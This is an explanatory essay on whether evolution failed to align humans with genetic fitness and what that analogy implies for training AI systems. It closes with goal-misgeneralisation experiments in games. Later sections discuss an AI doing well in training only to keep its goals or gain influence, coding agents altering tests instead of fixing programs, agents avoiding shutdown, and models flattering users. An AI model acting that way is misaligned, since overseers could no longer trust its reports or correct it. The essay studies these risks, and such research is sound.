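| 85% | 2.55 times | 20 years | 410 million |
| About 62% | 1.87 times | 30 years | 41 million |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 46 years | 8 million |
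| 33% | None | Never | 400,000 |

Lower birth rates would have the same effect. With 85 per cent retention, the doubling time also rises to 30 years if women have 4.4 children instead of six.

Retention and birth rates are both unlikely to stay constant during such growth. At 410 million, the Amish would outnumber the present population of the United States. They now trade with a much larger economy and use hospitals whose doctors have far more schooling than the Amish allow their own children. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time, and their families rely partly on public support, which would be harder to sustain if most taxpayers were Haredi. As such groups grow, some members may need more schooling and more contact with outsiders, which could make leaving easier. Hanson expects that if these groups did take over, they would build new rich and peaceful societies whose values would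 also drift.

Their numbers can also grow without any genetic change. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and most of the adults they know are Amish, so they learn few of their values from outsiders. A norm of large families can then spread even if the people who follow it were born with no stronger wish for children than anyone else. If many people leave the community, they take any genes that favour large families with them, but they may not keep the norm.

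### What a correction would restore

If selection does strengthen the wish for children, people will have a proxy for fitness that works better in a world with contraception than the desire for sex does. They still won't desire fitness itself. A woman who badly wants a baby may be happy with an adopted one, or with one from a donated egg. She may also stop at three children because she wants only three, even if she could raise six. And her wish could stop serving fitness in new conditions, as the songbirds' preference for large eggs did when Tinbergen offered them a plaster dummy.

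Selection could also raise births without affecting anyone's wish for children. If some women had a genetic tendency to get headaches from the pill, and they stopped taking it and had more children, that tendency would become more common. Forgetfulness about contraception could spread in the same way.

Any such correction would be slower than the changes it had to correct. South Korea's fertility fell from about 4.5 children per woman in 1970 to 0.75 in 2024, within two generations. At Collins and Page's rate of 0.3 children a generation, a return to 2.1 would take four and a half generations, or about 135 years, if nothing else pushed fertility down in the meantime. Selection would favour whatever leads people to have children under present conditions, including today's contraceptives, schools and jobs, but those conditions would probably have changed by the end of that period.

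## Did evolution fail to align humans with fitness?

Even a strong inherited wish for children would not be a wish for fitness. Several writers on AI alignment take this as a warning. Selection favoured whatever spread genes for hundreds of millions of years, yet humans, the only species able to understand this, mostly ignore it when planning a family. These writers argue that if selection did not produce minds that want what it selected for, people who train AI systems may also fail to produce systems that want what they are trained for. Some critics reject the claim about humans, arguing that evolution had no goal for humans to miss, or that humans have achieved it spectacularly.

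### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either to spread their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. A biologist today who understands inclusive fitness could, in principle, decide what to eat and when to have sex by working out what would spread her genes. But people invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with that calculation.

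Soares thinks intelligence corrects beliefs but not desires. Accurate beliefs help with almost any aim, so clever people want to improve theirs. They have no similar reason to bring their desires into line with the process that produced them. He adds that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But if both were equally clever and could understand fitness, he doesn't think this difference would be a reason to expect the chimpanzees to give up their hunger more readily.

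Soares later proposed a test in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your genes. Anyone whose ultimate aim was fitness would gladly accept, but most people would be appalled. Soares says he would accept death if the replacement pursued his own considered values, which suggests that fear of dying is not the only reason people would refuse the first offer. But he also says he would expect the replacement to bring him back before long, so the two offers are not quite comparable.

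He avoids this problem with a gentler test, asking whether you would stop caring about your children if they moved from their bodies into computers and left their genes behind. Most parents presumably would not, which suggests that they love their children and not their children's genes.

These tests are good evidence that people do not aim for fitness. Symons, Tooby and Cosmides already held that no animal does. But the tests don't show that people behave maladaptively. A mother of ten might refuse to let anyone replace her, and she would still love her children without their genes, but her fitness could be very high.

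### Was there a target to miss?

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that evolution never optimised people for fitness. Selection acts on particular traits, favouring longer fur when the climate cools and shorter fur when it warms. Among bacteria, it can favour making a toxin and its antidote at one time and making neither at another. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait under given conditions and is not a target. If selection favoured different traits in our ancestors at different times, we should expect people to want many things, and these varied desires are not a departure from a single goal.

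*Concepts of fitness and selection* supports his description in more technical terms. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

A reader replied to Sotala that selecting for traits and selecting for fitness are two descriptions of the same process. Growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat can count as one trait, a rule that sets fur length by temperature, and some animals have such a rule. A complete set of rules for every possible environment would amount to maximising fitness. Selection would favour that set if an animal could have it, but no genome or brain is large enough to hold it. Animals instead have a few simple rules that work where their ancestors lived.

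Human desires can diverge from what evolution selected for even if evolution has no goals. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, the blogger TekhneMakre came to accept that evolution has no goals in the sense that matters here, because it doesn't look ahead or prefer some futures to others. TekhneMakre therefore distinguished two cases: an agent may make another agent that acts against its maker's goals, or a process may select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that pursues something else. Humans are an example of the second case.

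Saying that evolution had no target removes the suggestion that humans disappointed somebody, but it doesn't change what we observe. Genes spread in the past if their bearers left more descendants than others did. The minds those genes helped to build want food, status and a family of a certain size. In modern Sweden, acting on these wants seems to leave people with fewer descendants than they could have had.

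Sotala accepts that behaviour can change in new conditions. He also accepts a weak version of the argument, that a trained mind may depart from what its training favoured by some unknown amount, but he rejects the strong version, that the human record shows the departure will be catastrophic. He thinks people's basic motives have changed little. An ancient warrior might find office life contemptible, and we would be horrified by his slave-taking, but modern readers still understand what the characters in Homer want.

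One of Sotala's critics answered that old motives can lead to new actions. Fear of death, curiosity and concern for others do not determine any particular behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with these same motives learned how smallpox spread, set up international organisations and got rid of it. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood this and might have cheered the doctors.

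Both are right about smallpox, but Sotala compares modern motives with ancestral ones, while Soares compares motives with fitness. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A couple who want a comfortable home and a good start for their children may have much the same motives as their ancestors and still leave half as many descendants as they could.

### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks alignment should be judged by its outcome. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of more than 10,000. That is about right if one counts individuals, since there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. According to *The Selfish Machine*, people and their livestock also make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals.

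Cannell thinks the objection that people don't consciously aim for fitness focuses on a detail of the mechanism and ignores how well it works. A brain running on about 20 watts could not calculate the effect of every action on its genes, so he thinks a collection of simpler desires promotes fitness better. The models of hunger and thirst described earlier support this view. He also doesn't think it matters that many individuals leave no descendants, because that is normal in most species. And if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find traces of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs, that had died out in this way.

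The absence of ruins from any earlier species on Earth is weak evidence. It suggests that none reached our stage, which leaves one case to learn from. Cannell himself notes that we could not be discussing the question if our ancestors had died out.

A more serious problem is that selection does not favour large populations as such. TekhneMakre's reply to Cannell describes a gene that helps its carriers but slightly harms everyone in the species. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each person reproduces alone and that a share p of the population carries the gene. People without it leave

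1.05 − 0.25p

surviving offspring each, and carriers leave 10 per cent more than that. While the gene is rare, the population grows by about 5 per cent a generation. Once about a third of people carry the gene, the population starts to shrink. When everyone carries it, each person leaves only 0.88 offspring. The gene nevertheless goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations, because carriers always do better than non-carriers. A gene with the opposite effects, which cost its carriers a little and helped everybody, would disappear.

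Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger units. If a harmful gene ruins one population, others without it may take over the territory. This can happen, but the estimates from New Guinea suggest that selection among human groups is slow, and TekhneMakre thinks that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* makes the related point that in species that reproduce sexually, selection depends on a gene's share of the species' descendants, not on the growth of the species as a whole.

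The measure also gives odd results for other species. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which by some measures make up more of life than humans do. One of Cannell's readers suggested measuring success by total body mass, but by that measure cattle do better than humans. Cattle do well because farmers breed them, so their numbers don't show whether they have the right desires.

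The growth of the human population has a similar weakness as evidence. People developed farming and medicine largely to avoid hunger and death, and the population grew as a result. TekhneMakre argues that technology makes people more powerful whatever they want, so we should look at what they do with that power to find out what they want. He expects them to leave fewer and fewer copies of their genes. Cannell rightly objects that this forecast cannot count as evidence against humanity's record so far. But the Swedish study's finding that small families reduce fitness does not depend on a forecast.

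Cannell has still shown that minds that want only proxies for fitness can produce much of what selection favoured, and for a very long time. If extinction is the worst outcome, humans have so far avoided it.

### Most people want children

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points to people who could have sex without having children for the rest of their lives, but decide to have children anyway. They stop using condoms because they think raising a family will be enjoyable and meaningful. Some go through IVF, which involves injections, expense and repeated disappointment, and none of the pleasure of sex. If people cared only about that pleasure, reliable contraception should have brought births close to zero.

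This is good evidence that people cared about having children as well as sex. They still want children after a change that could have shown that wish to be only a side effect. But most people want only a few children, and many would be satisfied with an adopted child.

A reader of the same essay answered with the example of sperm donation. A man who donates often enough can father hundreds of children with little effort, while most men have one or two. The reader estimates that men who don't donate forgo a fitness increase of more than 10,000 per cent. For comparison, the gene for digesting milk in adulthood, one of the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans, gave its carriers an advantage of about 5 per cent.

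Men in general could gain less than these figures suggest. Most women don't need donated sperm, and British clinics limit each donor to ten families. If every man tried to father hundreds of children, nearly all would fail, because each extra child one man fathered would usually mean one fewer for another man. But the example still shows what men want. If many of them cared greatly about spreading their genes, clinics would have long waiting lists of volunteers, whereas Britain has a shortage of donors, according to the reader.

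Cannell replies that some people seem to pursue fitness, and mentions men who have broken the law to father more children through sperm donation. But such people are rare, and a man may want hundreds of children for reasons other than spreading his genes, such as vanity.

### Careers our ancestors never knew

Status provides a different kind of reply. *Thou Art Godshatter*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, also suggests that the concept of fitness came too late for anyone to want it. Some people go further and think selection could only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or smooth skin.

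Eli Tyre offers a counterexample in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. People will spend decades on a career that did not exist in their great-grandparents' time to win the respect of others in the field. Others want military honours, citations from other scientists, or a reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual tastes. A man attracted to a woman's looks does not usually stop finding her attractive when he learns that she is infertile, so his desire seems to be for the signs of fertility. Nobody can list the sights and sounds that people want in the same way when they want status.

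Tyre at first thought this cast doubt on the whole idea that evolution failed to align humans with fitness. After many objections, he granted that it did fail, but maintained that it made at least one abstract concept into a long-term goal. If he is right, something other than the abstractness of fitness must explain why people don't desire it.

It is hard to say whether even this is true, because nobody has defined status independently of what people seek. Tyre himself says that "social status" may just be our name for whichever parts of ancestral status-seeking survived. One of his readers learned that grooming marks status among some primates but felt no urge to be groomed. Another agreed that people make long-term plans for status, but thought most people have several loosely related wants rather than one precise goal.

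In his reply to Tyre, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the brain produces a reward when we sense that someone, especially a friend or a person we admire, feels good about us. The reward first comes from people we meet face to face, and learning extends it to similar situations, such as praise online. On this account, pursuing approval leads to status, but it might not always do so. Byrnes mentions the possibility of everyone becoming addicted to flattering digital companions.

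Suppose a woman discovers that her thousands of online admirers are all automated accounts. If their admiration immediately becomes worthless to her, she wanted the regard of real people, but if she keeps enjoying it and posting for more, she wanted the signs of regard. Both reactions seem possible, and we would learn more from how common each is than from the length of people's careers.

Even if people want status for its own sake, it is still a proxy for fitness. The desire has adapted well to new careers, but in Albuquerque the children's success brought their fathers no extra grandchildren. The desire for status is therefore good evidence that selection can produce a robust goal, but not that the goal reliably serves fitness.

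### Dynomight's two questions

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, Dynomight asks how well evolution broke fitness down into simpler sub-goals and, separately, how well it aligned people to those sub-goals.

Dynomight, a blogger, admits that the second question may make no sense, since selection never favoured a sub-goal except as a means to reproduction. Dynomight suggests counting successes and ignoring failures. If people reliably avoid rotten smells, that shows selection can produce such an aversion, even though it did so only because avoiding rotten food helped people to reproduce. Failures are ignored because something people don't care about may not have mattered for reproduction. The sub-goals also need to have been important in ancestral conditions. Otherwise, watching hours of short videos on a phone would count as something evolution had successfully aligned people to do.

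Dynomight takes seven sub-goals from a list that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues published in 2010 and scores how strongly people still pursue each one. A score of ten means people pursue it as strongly as they did in our evolutionary past.

| Sub-goal | Score | Dynomight's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other physical needs | 9.5 | People avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
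| Safety | 9 | People fear violence and accidents, but judge uncertain risks poorly |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could have more friends if they made some effort |
| Status | 10 | Interest seems undiminished |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Interest is high, despite substitutes and other things to do |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has fallen since the 1980s, but ancestral rates are uncertain |
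| Parenting | 7 | People go to great lengths to have children, but fertility is falling |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up, and nobody knows how strongly our ancestors pursued most of these things. The average also gives friendship the same weight as parenting, even though parenting matters far more for fitness today. Still, the scores help locate the problem. People still care about the things their ancestors cared about, but those things lead to descendants less reliably than before, and nobody has a separate desire that would compensate.

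Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the breakdown into sub-goals failed badly, because none of the sub-goals gives people a reason to donate sperm or eggs, which is now by far the most effective way to spread one's genes. The other is that evolution did rather well, because one can imagine people inventing birth control and then having no more babies.

Falling birth rates could reflect either kind of failure. Parents who love their two children and never wanted a third pursue the parenting sub-goal strongly. Their small family reflects a gap in the sub-goals, because wanting to look after children is not the same as wanting many of them. A couple who would like a third child but care more about their careers fit the second kind better, because their desire for children is too weak. Dynomight points out that culture also partly explains why people have the children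 they do, since many parents raise their children to want families of their own.

Suppose a couple have two children, whom they love, and could have raised four. The writers in this debate mostly agree about such couples but disagree about what to compare them with. Soares compares them with people who want fitness for its own sake, a standard the couple would not meet even if they had four children. Sotala compares their motives with those of their ancestors and finds them similar. Cannell considers the whole species, which numbers eight billion. The Swedish study was an attempt to estimate how much fitness such a couple gives up by stopping at two, which none of these comparisons measures.

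## Does the comparison with evolution carry over to training an AI?

Even if human desires have diverged from what selection favoured, AI systems need not diverge from what their developers intend. Whether the comparison carries over depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution, and on which part of evolution one compares it with.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights, which start out close to random. During training, a computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its output (the loss) and works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

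new w = w − η(∂L/∂w)

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as the weight rises, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, which it multiplies by its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network answers 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. With η at 0.05, one step raises the weight to 1.8 and the answer to 3.6, which reduces the loss to 5.76. Developers first use this method, called gradient descent, to train a language model to predict text. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

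### Two ways to draw the comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training run to natural selection. Both processes make many small changes, favour whatever does well on some measure, and can produce a mind that nobody designed in detail. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), compares the training run to one person's learning over a lifetime. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's.) In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write before training starts, and the engineers take the place of evolution.

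| AI development | If evolution is the training run | If a lifetime is the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose the program and the rewards | No counterpart | Natural selection shapes the genome |
| The training run | Selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| What training adjusts | The genome | Connections in the brain |
| The measure that guides training | Inclusive fitness | Rewards such as sweetness or approval |
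| The trained system | A human being | An adult's knowledge, habits and desires |

The lesson we draw from condoms depends on whether we compare AI training to evolution or to a human lifetime. If we compare it to evolution, a couple who use condoms are like a trained system that doesn't pursue the measure used in its training. If we compare it to a lifetime, the couple learned from pleasure, affection and other rewards, not from fitness, so we should ask whether they still pursue what rewarded them.

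The AI researcher Quintin Pope, who wrote *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), thinks people mostly do. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them. Researchers can also study billions of people as they learn, whereas the human species evolved only once. Pope once estimated that about 60 per cent of our evidence on how goals arise from training should come from human learning and about 4 per cent from evolution. He later gave more weight to experiments on AI systems.

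But people don't always pursue reward either. Pope imagines a button that would activate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but kill someone they love. He expects most people to refuse to press it, because they care about what they have come to value, not about the reward signal.

In Byrnes's mapping, goals can therefore diverge at two points. A person's values can differ from what rewarded her, and what rewarded her can differ from what raised her fitness. Likewise, an AI system could pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and its training could reward something other than what its developers wanted.

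### The case for transfer

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to undermine the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

One objection is that training depends on how a system behaves, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A forager who wants sweetness and one who wants energy will both eat ripe fruit and honey and leave bark alone, so nobody could tell their goals apart from a record of their meals. But only the one who wants sweetness has a reason to take a drink sweetened with sucralose.

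On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that the gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small in the ancestral environment and grew large once they could make fast food. He expects something similar when an AI that is helpful today becomes much more capable.

Having more options can help someone who chooses by a proxy, even if her choice falls further short of the best one available. Suppose she picks whichever option scores highest on the proxy, and each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. Let values and errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten options, her choice has a true value of about 1.1 on average, and the best one available has about 1.5. With a million options, the figures are about 3.4 and 4.9. But if a few options have enormous errors, she will tend to choose one of those,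 and its true value may be no better than average. Sucralose shows that such options exist, but not how often an AI would meet them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that some faults in an AI's goals might appear only after the AI had thought about those goals at length, modified itself or built other AIs. Developers would then find the faults too late to correct them. This claim is an important part of their case for extreme danger, and it needs separate evidence because there is no record in human evolution of people redesigning their own minds.

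*The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises a simpler version of the argument, in which evolution is like a loss function, humans don't want to minimise that loss, and so AIs won't want to minimise theirs. Even if this conclusion were true, it would not be bad news in itself, because developers don't need a language model to want to predict text accurately. They need it to be helpful and honest, and the worry is that its goals might match helpfulness only under the conditions of its training.

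### The genome bottleneck

Selection changes genes, and genes shape a person's desires only indirectly. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, contrasts roughly 25,000 human genes with roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain. The genome has about three billion letters, and each can carry two bits of information, which makes about six billion bits. Even if one bit were enough to describe a connection, the genome could separately specify at most about one connection in 17,000, and the brain has to learn the rest.

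The same difficulty came up with the missing desire for grandchildren. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that it applies to most learned concepts, including death, and that genes therefore cannot directly make people afraid whenever they think about dying.

Turner uses the example of people born blind to challenge the idea that learned concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone. He argues that their brains develop very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people seem to care about others as much as sighted people do. Turner concludes that such values probably come from general learning guided by fairly simple rewards. He first put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts below 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation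 with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3.

Gradient descent directly adjusts the whole network, including the parts that represent learned concepts. If Turner is right, selection couldn't directly adjust the concepts people learn, so we can infer little about what training can do from selection's failure to give people a desire for descendants.

Some of Turner's readers thought that genes could get round the problem. A crude inborn detector can guide early learning and then give way to what the animal has learned. A newly hatched gosling, for instance, follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and soon learns to recognise her in particular. Another reader pointed out that animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had large brains, so larger brains could later learn which objects affected those states. The rats that suddenly approached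 a salt lever when they lacked sodium fit this suggestion. Neither mechanism would easily produce a desire for fitness, though, because no bodily signal tracks it.

A more serious difficulty is that developers can change a network's weights directly but cannot directly choose its goals. Turner himself starts from this problem. Someone who wants to build an AI that values trees cannot know in advance which weights will represent trees. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score, and if a wish to help people and a wish for their approval lead to the same answers in training, they get the same score. Without the bottleneck, developers have better tools than selection had, but they still have to find training conditions in which the two wishes lead to different behaviour.

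### What engineers can do that selection could not

Byrnes thinks that developing AGI would resemble evolution's production of the human brain only if people ran an automated search for a mind, the search did most of the design, and the finished mind could think without the search continuing to change it. He considers this unlikely because engineers usually design things themselves. For example, the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves, and people invented the well-known learning algorithms without an automated search.

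Today's language models fit the comparison better than this suggests. People designed the network's general layout, but training produced most of its detailed workings, including the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. Byrnes acknowledged something similar about GPT-3, an early large language model, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

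He also did not claim that his own mapping was more reassuring, since he expected difficult alignment problems under either mapping. In a later essay he imagines evolution as an engineer called Ev, who gives people a taste for sweetness and an urge to explore. She is surprised when they enjoy cola and explore video game worlds without leaving the house.

Pope objects to calling the ancestral world humans' training environment and the modern world their deployment environment, because people never stop learning. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are more like two systems trained on different data than one system moved to a new setting. Pope therefore thinks we can learn little from the differences between them about how a trained AI will behave in new conditions.

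But some people meet new conditions as adults. A woman may first get the pill at 30, and the Brazilian women who had fewer children after television arrived had grown up without it. Foragers and office workers also have similar inborn rewards. Comparing them shows how rewards that suited one environment can affect behavior in another, which matters to developers who reuse a reward function for new tasks.

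Developers also have practical advantages over selection. They can choose the training data and correct rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. They can test a system in situations designed to make it fail, look for signs of its goals in its internal activity, and retrain it. They can also avoid rewarding a drive to multiply or gain power, which selection often favoured. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to animal breeding by people who know what they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines breeding humans to be friendly and open to correction. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it plausibly wouldn't break down until the humans being bred were far more capable than people today.

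Breeding can also produce unintended behavior. Some border collies, which were bred to herd sheep, try to herd children and bicycles. An owner can see this and train the dog to stop, but a fault that appeared only when an AI system had great power would be harder to correct. Similarly, a ruler cannot find out whether a general is disloyal by giving him one battalion at a time, because a disloyal general would wait until he had enough to seize the throne. The ruler could stage an opportunity to rebel, but this would test the general only if he believed it was real.

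Yudkowsky and Soares address the differences between selection and training, which their book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists among the chapter's topics. According to AI Frontiers, they respond to the hope of inspecting a system by arguing that engineers understand the link between a model's weights and its behaviour even less well than biologists understand the link between DNA and behaviour. This limits what inspection can do at present, but researchers can improve their methods, and even a partial view of a system's goals gives them information that played no part in selection.

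### Culture and the speed of change

Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Human history looks like a precedent, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little change in their genes.

Pope explains the human case by culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome only once. In most species, Pope argues, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of what they learn on to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as selection does.

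This figure assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. Other animals also pass some of what they learn to the next generation. Young songbirds learn songs from older birds, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. A full explanation would have to cover why human culture grew so much faster than theirs.

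Pope's argument about AI depends less on the exact figure. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of systems for a billion steps each and throwing away what they learned. A new system therefore has no comparable body of discarded learning to draw on. He accepts that abilities could still grow quickly if AIs did AI research or collected their own training data. But he expects such growth to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and he thinks researchers can test its risks on existing systems.

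Quintin Pope concludes that we should stop using evolution to forecast AI development if we understand what caused the human leap and that cause is absent from AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most comparisons with the past. Explaining one episode in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant.

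Pope's conclusion is reasonable for the mechanism he describes. If culture fully explains the human leap and AI has nothing similar, the leap is no extra reason to expect one in AI. But the problem of the two foragers arises whenever they meet an option that separates sweetness from energy, however fast their abilities grow. Slower growth would give developers more time to notice which goal a system had learned.

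### If selection had continued

Biologists have understood inclusive fitness only since 1964, so selection has had about two generations to act on people who could know of it, far too few for a desire for fitness to spread. A language model, by contrast, can learn from its training text how developers train AI systems, and developers then continue to train it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a thought experiment that makes the human case more like AI training. In it, technology stays frozen while selection on humans continues for far longer. People might come to value fitness itself, or something that closely matches it under those conditions, such as having many healthy descendants. Or they might value something else and pursue fitness as a means to it.

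Three women with these different values might each raise ten children. Suppose technology then starts to advance again, and a clinic offers to spread their genes through thousands of children they will never meet. The woman who values fitness accepts. The woman who wants descendants may refuse if she actually enjoys having a large family around her. The third woman had ten children only so that her religion would outnumber its rivals, and she loses interest in having more when she finds a better way to make converts.

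An AI like the third woman would be the hardest to detect. It might do well in training to keep its goals or gain influence, and stop when doing well no longer helped. More training could make it behave better without changing what it wanted. Carlsmith's possibilities show why good behaviour in training can have several explanations, but not how likely each one is, because nobody can run the experiment on humans.

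### Learning from how genes align brains

Miller thinks alignment researchers should study how selection, over some 540 million years, has produced animal brains that mostly serve their genes, even though genes are slow and cannot perceive anything. He compares the genes to people, and the brains to the far more capable AI systems that people may build.

He uses a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Their creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each inherited an action network, which selected its actions, and an evaluation network, which rated its situation as good or bad. Learning changed the action network so that the creature more often reached situations its evaluation network rated as good. The environment supplied no rewards, so a creature with a bad evaluation network could become better and better at running towards predators. Over many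 generations, selection favoured creatures whose evaluations led them to learn useful behaviour.

Animals evaluate food, mates, danger and other things separately, and Miller suggests that developers likewise divide alignment into narrower problems. They might study defences against disease when protecting an AI from cyberattacks, and food sharing among primates when designing an AI to share electricity and computing power with people. For a robot that looks after children, they might study how animals care for young that are not their own.

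Such drives would have their own weaknesses. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks because they follow a simple rule, and a robot with a rule that simple might also respond to the wrong signals. Miller's proposal is more useful as a source of designs to test than as evidence that any of them would be safe.

He also warns that selection reached its results only after quadrillions of animals had failed, whereas people may get few chances with a powerful AI. Byrnes replies that the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because selection solves easy problems by trial and error too.

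### Values without evolved drives

Heylighen thinks fears of AI often rest on a false comparison with animals. An animal has to keep itself alive and compete for resources, so selection gave it drives to do both. Language models have no such history. Developers and users favour useful models, and users supply the models' goals. *The Selfish Machine* describes a similar contrast with alien life. Aliens that evolved by natural selection might well share human selfishness and hunger for power, but optimists argue that AIs need not.

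Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. They learn to continue text, and most authors write plans their readers would find acceptable. A model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would not propose using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training text would make that a plausible next step.

Training on human text gives some reason to expect a language model to begin with more familiar values than a system that learned only from a score. But murderers, swindlers and tyrants also appear in that text, and a model that predicts it well has to predict what they would say. A model can therefore learn what people value without acting on those values.

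Heylighen's account fits a model that continues text better than it fits an agent that learns by reinforcement. Rewarding an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests strengthens whatever steps led to the reward, even if a human would be unlikely to plan them. Some coding agents have altered the tests instead of fixing the program. An agent might also avoid shutdown without any evolved fear of death, because it can't finish its task once it stops. Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure encourages reward hacking, and that models selected to please their users may flatter them and confirm their delusions.

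He doubts that any system could pursue a single goal across the whole world, because it would have to consider too many possibilities. He calculates that even chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. But chess programs beat the best human players by searching a small number of promising moves and estimating the rest. The real world is much harder to predict than a chessboard, but a system doesn't need a perfect plan to pursue a harmful goal effectively.

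The absence of evolved drives removes one reason to expect AIs to seek power. It doesn't rebut the argument about sweetness, which doesn't depend on selfishness or a drive to dominate. The desire for sweetness once led people to energy, and a diet cola satisfies that desire while providing almost none.

### What the comparison can and cannot support

The human case supports two claims about AI:

- Divergence is possible. A process that strongly favours one result can produce a mind that pursues other things, and a single example is enough to refute anyone who says this cannot happen.
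- Some mechanisms are worth looking for. A proxy can separate from a goal when new options appear, and a learner can keep a value after the conditions that taught it have changed. Researchers can test whether either happens in AI systems.

It doesn't support two stronger claims:

- A particular AI will probably diverge. Someone who thought every probability equally likely beforehand would put the chance of divergence at 2/3 after seeing one case, but only if training an AI were a fair repeat of human evolution. The differences between them make even that figure unreliable.
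- The divergence will be large. Neither the Swedish estimates nor the size of the human population tells us how far an AI's goals would be from those its developers intended, or how much harm the difference would do.

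## Do AI systems come apart from their training objective in the same ways?

Researchers can train an AI system many times and vary one condition at a time, which they can't do with human evolution. They have found counterparts to several of the human failures. Some of the evidence comes from simple video games, and some from mathematical models that involve no AI system. The most dramatic case, in July 2026, was not a planned experiment and involved about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test.

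### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

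This is goal misgeneralisation, the pursuit in new conditions of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from simple incompetence, and Langosco and colleagues offer a way to tell the two apart. Let τ be the path a program takes, p_agt(τ) the probability of that path if the program is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the program has no goal. A program misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

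p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, one program walked to where its target used to be. The formula gave a probability above 0.99 that this program was pursuing a goal. For another program, which got stuck, the probability was about 0.07.

Another of their games, Keys and Chests, is a closer parallel to human appetites. The agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A taste for sugar may have a similar history. Where sweet food was scarce, people did well to eat nearly all they could find, so there was little selection pressure to limit the appetite.

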